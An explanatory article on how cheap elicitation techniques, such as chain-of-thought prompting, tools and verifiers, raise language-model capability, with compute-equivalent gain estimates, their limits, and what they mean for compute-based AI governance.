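# Large capability gains from cheap elicitation ideas such as chain-of-thought prompting

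## What elicitation is and why its cost matters

In artificial intelligence, elicitation means getting a trained model to show abilities that it has but does not display by default. The best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The model then solves problems that it otherwise gets wrong, without any retraining. Related techniques involve a little further training or connect the model to outside software, and some of them raised test scores by an amount that would otherwise have required several times more training. People who work on AI safety are interested in these gains partly because they cost so little and partly because safety researchers came up with several of the techniques.

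How cheap these gains were, and whether models were capable of them long before anyone tried to elicit them, depends a good deal on what counts as a cost.

### Making and running a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It calculates these probabilities using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training starts from random weights. The developer feeds in text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the network picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of problem-solving as by-products of learning to predict text. Developers call this stage pre-training and its result a base model. According to the *International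 AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A base model continues text, so it may well respond to a question with five more questions instead of an answer, since many web pages contain lists of questions. Developers therefore train it further, with far less data, in a stage called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model examples of good answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a second model fitted to human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

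The weights then stay fixed while people use the model. The user writes a prompt, the text that the model receives, and the model computes its reply one token at a time. This process is called inference, and its cost grows with the length of the reply. Writing a prompt costs nothing, but one that makes the model write ten times as much makes each answer roughly ten times as expensive. Many products also place the model inside a scaffold, a program that supplies prompts, tools and memory and controls when to call the model again.

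The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave an unusually clear breakdown of its training costs in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), or $5.328 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. Extending the length of text the model could handle cost another $238,000. Post-training cost $10,000, about 0.2% of the total.

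That is near the low end, and post-training can be expensive. The Allen Institute for AI reported in *Olmo 3* (2025) that its 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days of pre-training and 9 of post-training on 1,024 chips, at a total cost of $2.75 million. The team then ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, which adds about $225,000 at the same price. DeepSeek wrote in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that a later model matched the reasoning scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 thanks to a larger computational budget.

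Inference for a single user takes almost no computation compared with training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and inference takes two. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about as much computation as generating 44 billion answers of a thousand tokens each. A service with a billion users reaches that total after 44 answers per user, or after four or five if some technique makes every answer ten times as long.

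### Eliciting an ability and creating one

A model that does better after an intervention may have become more reliable at something it could already do, or it may have gained a new capability. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish these cases by "accessible support", the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. A technique elicits capability if it makes behaviours in that set more likely, and creates capability if it enlarges the set. The word "practically" is needed because a language model typically gives every string of tokens some probability above zero, so in principle it could already write any proof.

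If a base model gets a certain kind of arithmetic problem right in 5 attempts out of 100, using a better prompt to raise this to 80 is elicitation. But if the same model is asked for yesterday's closing price of a share, more attempts will produce only lucky guesses, because its training text ended months ago. Connecting it to a search engine lets it look the price up. This extends what the model can reach, and Li and Liu list tools and new information among the ways to do that.

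They also explain why a good deal of reinforcement learning may be elicitation, however large the improvement looks. Such training usually carries a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Write p₀(y) for the probability that the base model gives response y to some prompt, R(y) for the reward, and β for the strength of the penalty. The best distribution q under this trade-off is

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

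so training multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward. Take some invented numbers. The base model gives the right answer 1% of the time and a popular wrong answer 50% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0. If β is 0.5, the odds against the right answer shorten from 50 to 1 to about 7 to 1. If β is 0.125, they turn into 60 to 1 in its favour. A benchmark score would leap, although the right answer had been turning up all along. A response with p₀ of zero stays at zero whatever the reward.

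Long tasks are harder to classify. In a lengthy proof or a many-step job on a computer, each intermediate step may be so improbable that a complete success almost never appears in ordinary sampling, which leaves nothing for the reward to amplify. Li and Liu describe such behaviours as lying behind a barrier. To cross it, the model has to generate its attempts differently, for instance through a search that keeps promising partial solutions, or with feedback on single steps. They place this at the boundary of accessible support, closer to creating a capability than to eliciting one.

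The scheme's main weakness is that the boundary depends on the budget. A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 attempts is within reach for a laboratory but not for someone who pays by the query. Li and Liu accept this and present accessible support as a diagnostic idea that has no unique measure. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiments. In the experiments that test whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, the results depend largely on how many attempts the base model is allowed.

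Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, approach the distinction through the amount of information that training has to supply. Go through n training examples in order and, before the model learns from each one, record how surprising it found the correct answer, measured in bits. Add these up, then subtract what n fresh examples would cost the finished model:

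excess description length = Σ (surprise at example i, before training on it) − n × (average surprise of the final model)

Suppose there are 1,000 questions with four options each. A model that guesses blindly has a surprisal of 2 bits on each answer. If it could already do the task and just didn't know what kind of answer was expected, one example might be enough to show it, and its total surprisal would be about 2 bits. If it has to learn the subject and guesses on the first 400 questions, the total is at least 800 bits.

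Real models show this kind of gap. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper that uses the same measure, tested several model families on tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension. Eliciting a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and in many cases a few bits in a single example were enough to reach a large fraction of the model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one.

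As Donoway and colleagues point out, a model with a latent ability can get the same test score as a model without that ability, so failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks it.

People use "elicitation" loosely, and often include web browsers and other tools that, by Li and Liu's criterion, extend what a model can do. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) avoid this dispute in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* by using the broader term "post-training enhancements" for techniques that improve a model after its initial training, usually at a small fraction of that training's cost.

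### What "low compute" can mean

A technique can have a low one-time cost and a high cost per answer, or the reverse. Davidson and colleagues estimated both costs for a range of techniques. Chain-of-thought prompting needs no training but makes each answer about ten times as expensive. Toolformer, a model that learned to call a calculator and a search engine, needed extra training that cost about 0.1% of the original training run, and its answers then cost no more than before. Another technique is to train a verifier, a model that judges whether a solution is correct, and use it to pick the best of 100 attempts. Training the verifier costs about 0.05% of the original run, and each answer then costs about 200 times as much. That increase may not matter to someone who wants to show once that a model can do something, but it matters to a company that answers millions of questions a day.

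The cost of finding the technique is much harder to estimate. Davidson and colleagues did not estimate it, and they also left out human labour. DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 excludes earlier research and trial runs. The Olmo team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the large one, and the $2.75 million does not cover that work. Even during the final post-training, the team tried four learning rates in parallel for supervised fine-tuning, because theory offers little guidance on which settings suit a given base model. A fair estimate of what a successful idea cost to discover would presumably also include a share of the money spent on failed ones.

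An elicitation method that is cheap to apply can be expensive to discover. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on only 29 worked solutions brought out substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model. Training on 29 examples costs almost nothing, but the solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to write a long chain of thought before answering), which somebody had to build first. DeepSeek-V3's $10,000 of post-training also relied on the R1 series.

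### When only the idea was missing

Some of these techniques look so simple that one wonders why nobody used them earlier. For a gain to have been held up only by the lack of an idea, three conditions have to hold over the period of the delay:

- Suitable models existed, and the people who might have tried the technique had access to them.
- The technique worked on those models, well enough for someone to notice.
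- Trying it was cheap.

The second condition fails more often than one might expect. In the Qwen experiment, the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little from the worked solutions or got worse. If those had been the largest models available, a researcher who tried the right idea would have seen little or no benefit and abandoned it. Davidson and colleagues also note that post-training enhancements often become effective only once models are large enough.

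A correction to pre-training shows the same difficulty. Until 2022, developers followed a mistaken rule for dividing a computing budget between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. The better rule, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, needed no new machinery. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on where efficiency gains come from, gives one possible reason it came so late, which is that the mistake made little difference until training runs became huge. If so, developers found the better rule roughly when it began to matter, and the delay was less of an oversight than it looks.

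Even when all three conditions hold, the idea may not have been strictly missing, because someone may have had it and kept it private, or thought the result wasn't worth having.

A capability overhang consists of abilities that existing models could show with better use but that nobody has yet elicited. The forum post *we are likely in an ai overhang and this is bad* cites OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 as an example, since most of what people now know it can do was unknown at its release. Its author, who had studied open models at the company Conjecture, believes that current models also have many undiscovered abilities, because companies put more effort into building the next model than into studying the last.

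Several commenters, writing when GPT-5 was current, doubted this. One thought the overhang had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because large-scale reinforcement learning now draws out most of what is easy to reach. Another noted that xAI had spent about as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training it, so using up an overhang this way takes a lot of computation. A third asked for a single useful task that current models fail at but could do with better elicitation. The author replied that nobody could have named such a task for earlier models either, which is fair, though it also makes the claim hard to refute. Another reply suggested a better test, which is whether the best of today's techniques could bring the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago up to today's level. This can be tried only in retrospect, and whether the newest models have an overhang remains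 a matter of judgement.

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would soon have made a contribution if its author had not. It is separate from whether the idea was the bottleneck. Nobody might think of a technique for three years, even though it was already feasible, and then four groups might think of it in the same spring. The first group to publish would have advanced it by only weeks.

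### Why this matters for AI risk

Many proposals for governing AI focus on hardware. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes thresholds of training compute above which developers would have to report a run, submit to monitoring or stop altogether, and contrasts the growth of computing budgets with progress in algorithms, which achieves more with the same compute. Elicitation is especially easy to do without crossing such thresholds because it can take so little compute. Davidson and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4's training compute at around $50 million, which few organisations could afford. Some of the enhancements they studied needed less than 0.01% of the original training compute, which for a model of that size would cost under $5,000.

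A cheap technique can spread to anyone with access to a model. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them, and a method that someone finds next year will work on every copy already downloaded. A safety test at release therefore measures what the model can do with the techniques known at that date. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start below the level of capability thought dangerous. How wide to make it depends on the size of the overhang, which nobody knows. Capabilities would also keep growing during a pause in training larger models if people kept finding better ways to use the models they had.

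Safety researchers developed several of these techniques themselves, including RLHF, and may have sped up AI by doing so. Whether they did depends largely on whether others would have developed the techniques without them. Measuring an overhang could also speed up AI, because the only way to find out how much a model can do is to look for better ways of using it. The overhang post concedes that such research directly advances capabilities, since methods that work on weaker models would probably work on newer ones too.

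## Measuring the gains in training compute: the 2023 study of post-training techniques

Researchers who introduce a new technique usually report its gain on whichever test suits it. An extra 10 points on competition mathematics may mean more or less than an extra 10 points on a general knowledge quiz, and some tests don't use points at all. In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues therefore converted such results into one unit, the extra training compute needed for the same improvement. They covered five types of technique: tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice (generating several answers and picking one) and data (producing better material for fine-tuning).

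Davidson and colleagues based every estimate on other researchers' published results, usually from a single paper per technique, and are more confident in the overall pattern than in any single estimate. They found that most techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. The fine-tuning these techniques needed typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

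### Compute-equivalent gain

The unit is the compute-equivalent gain. Its calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance p without the technique.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, this time with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide one by the other: compute-equivalent gain = C′/C.

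The definition assumes that developers train every model optimally, so that C is the least compute that could give p.

Step 3 is the hard one because few laboratories train a whole series of models and publish the scores. Davidson and colleagues mostly looked for a small model with the technique that beat a larger model without it. The larger model scores below p*, so the ratio of its training compute to the smaller model's is a lower bound on the gain.

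Google's PaLM models came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion model by more than moving up to the 540-billion model did. Google trained all three on the same 780 billion tokens, so their training compute differs only by their number of parameters:

C′/C ≈ 540/62 ≈ 9

For Toolformer, the tool-using model, the comparison crosses model families. It builds on GPT-J, an open model that took about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train. It beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time:

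C′/C ≈ (3.1 × 10²³)/(1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20

It beat OPT, a 66-billion-parameter model, on question answering, which gives a gain of about 7. It showed no significant improvement on translation, although one of its tools was a translation system.

Where no convenient pair of models existed, Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Process supervision, for example, trains a verifier on people's judgements of each step of a solution. It added about 8 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark compared with a verifier trained on final answers. In the same experiments, a model with roughly 200 times more pre-training compute scored 20 points higher, so 8 points correspond to 200^(8/20), or about 8 times more compute.

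These are their estimates for nine techniques:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost per answer (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting (solved examples in the prompt) | over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests; about 2 on two other tests | none | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | about 9 on several benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Toolformer | over 20 on three kinds of question | 0.1% | 1 |
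| WebGPT (a model with a web browser) | over 13 on long-form questions | 0.01% | 1 |
| LATS (a scaffold that searches through many attempts) | over 10 on programming | none | 80 |
| Verification (best of 100 attempts) | over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
| Process supervision | about 8, on top of an ordinary verifier | 0.001% | 1 |
| Minerva (fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text) | over 67 on two hard benchmarks; about 5 on two easier ones | 10% | 1 |
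| InstructGPT (fine-tuning and RLHF) | over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many other tests | 0.3% | 1 |

The figure of 80 for LATS is probably too low. Lifland, Becker and Campos recalculated it as about 168 in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, and the developers of LATS confirmed the new number. InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 needs more caution because it is based on how often human judges preferred the model's answers, and the training optimised for human preference. Davidson and colleagues call that metric overly optimistic and estimate a gain of over 130 on the three ordinary benchmarks where InstructGPT improved most.

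### Paying with inference instead of training

Several of the large gains in the table require much more compute per answer, so some of the improvement may come simply from using more inference compute. The natural way to judge how much is to compare each technique with the larger model that would have reached the same score, because a larger model also takes more compute to run.

PaLM-540B needs about nine times as many operations per token as PaLM-62B. If chain-of-thought prompting makes the smaller model write ten times as much, each question takes about the same compute with either model, so the ninefold saving in training compute comes with almost no extra compute per question. The tradeoff looks worse for verification. It let a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 beat the 175-billion-parameter one, which needs about 26 times as much compute per token. But 100 attempts and 100 checks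 take 200 times as much compute as one answer from the small model, so each question takes nearly eight times as much compute as it would with the large model.

Villalobos and Atkinson surveyed techniques for trading training compute against inference compute in 2023. Their rule of thumb, quoted in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, is that a technique can typically save about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of either kind of compute by using somewhat more than one additional order of magnitude of the other. The range depends on the technique. If answers are easy to check, as when a program either passes its tests or fails them, repeated sampling can save up to three orders of magnitude of training compute by using six more of inference compute. If answers are hard to check, it can save only about one order of magnitude of training compute,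 for 1.45 of inference. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes thousands of programs and submits a few, is an example where answers are easy to check. Davidson and colleagues calculated that drawing a thousand times as many samples improved AlphaCode more than a hundredfold increase in its training compute would have.

This exchange rate also determines how a company should divide its computing budget. Suppose that multiplying training compute by 10^β allows a company to divide inference compute by 10^α at the same quality. If it now spends T on training and I on inference, moving a small distance x along this trade changes the total to

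T · 10^(βx) + I · 10^(−αx)

When the total is at its minimum, no such move can lower it, so the derivative at x = 0 must be zero. That gives βT = αI, so training should receive a share α/(α + β) of the total. If the exchange is even, training and inference receive equal shares. A company that spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could then switch to 10 and 10, reducing its total from 101 to 20. Anyone who cannot afford to train a larger model can't make this switch.

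Later estimates of the exchange rate are similar. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, ten times more inference often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared recent models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ operations used 111,300 tokens, while the best trained with a tenth as many operations used 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25), but these token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders. Tokens from a smaller model also take less computation, so the difference in actual computation is probably even smaller. Either way, the result fits the rule of thumb.

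Using more tokens can make up for less training compute only up to a point. In every half-year of releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off once models used enough tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. How much each model gains from extra tokens also varies by task. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, the larger with nine times the training compute. The larger model gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on another benchmark, tau2-bench.

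A high cost per answer need not last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the price of any fixed level of capability falls rapidly, and Ruiloba Portilla puts the median fall at 73-fold a year on one index of benchmarks. At that rate, if a method makes answers a hundred times as expensive, their price would fall back to the original level in just over a year.

### Where the measure misleads

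The estimates, described as lower bounds, are conservative in one respect, because the larger model in each pair still scored slightly lower than the smaller model using the technique. Other choices push the estimates up. When a benchmark offered several pairs of models, Davidson and colleagues normally kept the one with the highest gain. They also relied on papers whose authors had reasons to pick tests that favored their technique, and to compare it with a larger model only where the comparison looked good.

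The choice of baseline can matter just as much. The gain of over 10 for LATS is based on GPT-3.5 with the scaffold outscoring GPT-4 without it on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Lifland and colleagues collected four published scores for plain GPT-4 on that benchmark, ranging from 67% to 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9%, which is well above the lowest of those scores but about equal to the highest. The tenfold difference in training compute between the two models is also a guess by outsiders, because OpenAI has not published either figure.

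A gain can also be large because extra training does very little. Suppose a technique adds 10 points to a score. If ten times more training compute would also add 10 points, the gain is 10. If it would add only 2, matching the same technique takes five successive tenfold increases, and the gain is 100,000. Something similar happened with Minerva. A straight-line fit put its gain on a benchmark of competition mathematics at 1.2 million when the model also voted among many answers, and Davidson and colleagues regarded some of these fitted values as implausible. A language model without a scaffold cannot run code or browse the web, however much it is trained, so for many agent tasks C′ does not exist, and Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for most scaffolds.

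Most gains are also narrow. More training compute tends to improve a model at nearly everything, whereas a calculator helps with arithmetic. Toolformer's gain of 20 does not make it as useful overall as a model with 20 times the training compute.

Gains also vary with the size of the model, which makes their definition ambiguous. A gain could mean how much more training compute the plain model would need to match the improved one, or how much less the improved model would need to match the plain one. For a technique that works only on large models, the first may be a factor of 10 while the second is close to 1, because a smaller model would lose the benefit. Davidson and colleagues used the first definition, at whatever scale each original paper had tested.

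The estimated gain from chain-of-thought prompting can depend heavily on which models are compared. Google trained every PaLM model on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest one. That model was therefore weaker than it should have been for its compute, and a small model could overtake it too easily. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with data published in 2023 by Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic, whose models were probably better balanced. At 52 billion parameters, the gains on seven benchmarks ranged from 1.2 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, to 2 on HellaSwag, which tests common sense. An eighth benchmark, the algebra test AQuA, gave a meaningless 0.05 because the 175-billion-parameter model scored lower on it than the 52-billion one. Chain-of-thought prompting still raised the larger model's AQuA score by more than 10 points.

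So the gain fell from about 9 to between 1 and 2. Davidson and colleagues give two reasons: the models were better trained, and most of the new tests involved little mathematics or symbol manipulation. Both changed at once, so the data cannot separate their effects. The original PaLM gains already varied by task and were much smaller on some mathematics and common-sense benchmarks than on GSM8K. It seems safest to treat 9 as the gain for multi-step problems on one badly balanced family of models, and to expect much less on questions that mainly test knowledge.

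### Adding the gains together

If the gains from the techniques in the table multiplied, combining a few of them would improve performance as much as using millions of times more training compute. Davidson and colleagues thought this unlikely and expected diminishing returns, but they couldn't confirm this because they found too few papers that tested techniques both separately and together.

Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to fill the gap with estimates of their own, as part of work on risk assessment for the organisation SaferAI. They wanted to know how much more capable a published or stolen model would become as people found new ways to use it. They first adjusted each gain to an imagined average task. Chain of thought got 3, a compromise between the 9 from PaLM and roughly 1.5 from the later data. They then guessed how well each technique combined with earlier ones of its type, and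 merged the five types by sorting their gains from largest to smallest and discounting each more heavily than the last:

total gain = G₁ × G₂^0.6 × G₃^0.36 × G₄^0.216 × G₅^0.13

The study's totals for late 2023 were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into about 45,000. Multiplying them without the discount would give about 860 million, so the result depends heavily on the discount.

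The trend came to one order of magnitude a year, so each year's new techniques improved a fixed model about as much as ten times more training compute would have. With other discounts that Lifland and colleagues considered defensible, the rate ranged from 0.6 to 1.6 orders of magnitude a year, or from 4 to 40 times. They chose 0.6 as the central exponent by intuition and a few spot checks, and they say the write-up contains a lot of guesswork. They also set a limit of a hundredfold increase in inference cost, but two techniques on their list, verification and LATS, exceed it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions an informal estimate by Anthropic of only 3 times a year.

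The researchers had little direct evidence of how much the techniques' gains overlap, but it suggested less overlap than they expected. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, had a gain of about 4. LATS had a gain of about 400. Together they reached about 1,850, slightly more than the product of the two gains. This is only one benchmark, and it probably suits scaffolds unusually well.

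Lifland and colleagues concluded by the end of the project that the measure had serious flaws, especially over long periods. They doubted that any technique could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. The gain from improving a fixed model must therefore have a ceiling, which would not be visible in a trend line drawn through the early years. They recommended running combinations of techniques on the same model and forecasting the raw scores.

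### The measure since 2025

Researchers kept using compute-equivalent gain anyway, including for reasoning models. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Anson Ho and Arden Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models against their pre-training compute, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Estimates for two mathematics benchmarks and for Anthropic's Claude models were also around 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100 for Claude. The reasoning models had probably needed less than 20% more training compute.

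Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so the Claude comparison could roughly separate the sources of the gain. About half came from additional training and half from longer thinking. The two halves multiply, so a tenfold gain would split into two gains of roughly threefold each. Extended thinking also made the answers 10 to 20 times longer, so a single figure for a reasoning model means little without the number of tokens the model used. The gain also varies by benchmark, although only about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI had data for showed essentially no improvement.

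Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced the single number with a function, f(C), so that the gain can grow or shrink with scale. They defined it so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. This settles which of the two possible definitions applies. They studied pre-training algorithms, where experiments are easier to control. When they measured several improvements together, the gain was 7.9, although the improvements should have multiplied to 21.7. This supports the suspicion of diminishing returns, but it may not carry over to prompts and tools.

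*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrowness of single benchmarks with a statistical model that places many benchmarks and AI models on one scale, even when the models were not all run on the same tests. A gain on this scale is harder to inflate by choosing a favourable benchmark, but the scale inherits the weaknesses of the tests that go into it, and data on training compute remain scarce. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter surveys estimates of how fast AI software improves, which range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. None of them fully captures post-training, because developers publish too little about the compute they use for it.

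The question became practically important in November 2026, when OpenAI, through its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories pace themselves by limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a base model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the base model's perplexity does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. A model could therefore stay within the limit while becoming more capable through reinforcement learning.

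Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. The estimate does not rely on a hypothetical larger model, but it covers everything after pre-training, including reinforcement learning on a scale that few organisations can afford, so only an unknown part of the 52% came from cheap techniques.

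## Chain-of-thought prompting: how it works and what it gained

The roughly ninefold gain that chain-of-thought prompting gave PaLM on school mathematics came entirely from what the model wrote before its answer.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, by Kojima, Gu and colleagues, illustrates the effect with a word problem. A juggler has 16 balls, of which half are golf balls, and half of those are blue. The model has to work out the number of blue golf balls. When the prompt asked for the number straight away, GPT-3 answered 8, which is the number of golf balls and the result of only the first of two steps. It answered 8 again when the prompt began with a different problem and its answer, in which Roger has 5 tennis balls, buys two cans of 3, and ends up with 11. When the researchers added the working to Roger's answer (two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), the model wrote that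 16/2 = 8 balls were golf balls and 8/2 = 4 of those were blue. It also reached 4 without an example when the prompt started the model's reply with "Let's think step by step."

### Worked examples and a bare instruction

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which Google researchers released in January 2022, introduced the version with worked examples. The researchers wrote eight short problems with solutions by hand and put the same eight before almost every mathematics question they tested. For comparison, they used examples that gave only the final answers. PaLM-540B solved 18% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with the answer-only examples and 57% with the worked solutions. The previous record was 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the task and a verifier that chose among its solutions.

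The gain was largest on problems with several steps and tiny or negative on problems that need a single operation. PaLM gained very little on CSQA, a test of common sense, but it reached 75.6% on StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The previous best was 69.4%. Worked steps also helped models handle problems longer than the examples. In one toy task, models had to join the last letters of the words in a name. After seeing two-word examples with the steps written out, PaLM could often manage names with three or four words. It failed when the examples left out the steps.

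Chain-of-thought prompting still helped when the examples were worded differently. Two other members of the team wrote their own solutions to the same problems, and every version clearly beat the plain prompt.

In May 2022, Kojima and colleagues showed that the examples were not essential. Their method calls the model twice. The first prompt contains the question and "Let's think step by step", and the model continues with some reasoning. The second prompt contains all of that text plus a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model fills in the number. These are some of their results with a 2022 version of InstructGPT:

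| Task | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four words | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Tracking three shuffled objects | 31.3% | 52.4% |
| AddSub (simple addition and subtraction) | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| CommonsenseQA (the test that Wei and colleagues call CSQA) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

Eight worked examples did better than the one generic sentence, scoring 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. Eight examples with answers but no working scored only 33.8% and 15.6%, lower than the generic sentence on both tests.

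Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 openings on MultiArith. "First," scored 77.3%, almost as much as "Let's think step by step," while "Let's think" scored 57.5%. Openings that were irrelevant to reasoning, such as "Abrakadabra!" (15.5%), or that discouraged it, such as "Don't think. Just feel." (18.8%), did not meaningfully improve on the plain prompt's 17.7%.

Some of the baselines depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. On StrategyQA, the direct prompt scored 12.7% and the step-by-step prompt 54.8%. The questions are yes-or-no, so 12.7% is far worse than guessing and presumably reflects a problem with the format of the answers. Changing the phrase that asks for the final answer raised the direct score to 54.3% and eliminated the gain from step-by-step prompting. The same change raised the direct score on a coin-flipping task to 53.8%, but the step-by-step prompt still reached 87.8%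 there.

### Why writing the steps helps

Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic about errors. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, in *NN Inner Monologue*, treats a word problem as a sequence of steps in which one mistake spoils everything after it. If the model gets each step right with probability p, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. For five steps:

0.90⁵ ≈ 0.59  and  0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95

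On a five-step problem, a model that is 90% reliable per step succeeds about 60% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable succeeds about 95% of the time. Over 20 steps, the success rates would be 12% and 82%. Writing out the steps turns one hard prediction into several easy ones, such as 16/2, which the model gets right much more reliably. Gwern suggests that getting the same improvement from a larger model with a plain prompt might take more than ten times the scale.

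This toy model assumes that errors are independent and that the language model never corrects one. It fits some of the failures reported in 2022. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions from LaMDA, another Google model, and judged 46% of them almost correct, with only a calculation slip, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. The other 54% had serious errors of understanding or coherence, which the toy model doesn't explain. Extra steps can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, as Kojima and colleagues found when their model kept reasoning after reaching the right answer.

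A deeper reason lies in how language models compute. Nearly all of them are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Within a layer, the attention operation lets each position use information from earlier positions, and the network does this for all positions in parallel. The layers run one after another, so the number of layers limits how many operations can depend on each other's results, and this limit stays the same however many steps a question needs.

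Writing a token removes this limit because the model feeds the token back into its first layer on the next pass. Any result the model has put into words is then available for further computation through all the layers. The longest possible chain of dependent operations therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens written.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything that a Boolean circuit with T gates can. In their proof, the model writes the value of each gate in order, one per token. For each gate, attention looks up the earlier values that feed into it, and the rest of the layer combines them with AND, OR or NOT.

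The written tokens also serve as memory. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a long tape. A transformer has nowhere to store such a tape, but Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* how it can simulate the machine using the tokens it writes. Each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol written and the direction of movement. To find the symbol at the current tape position, the model adds up the past movements to locate that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol it wrote then.

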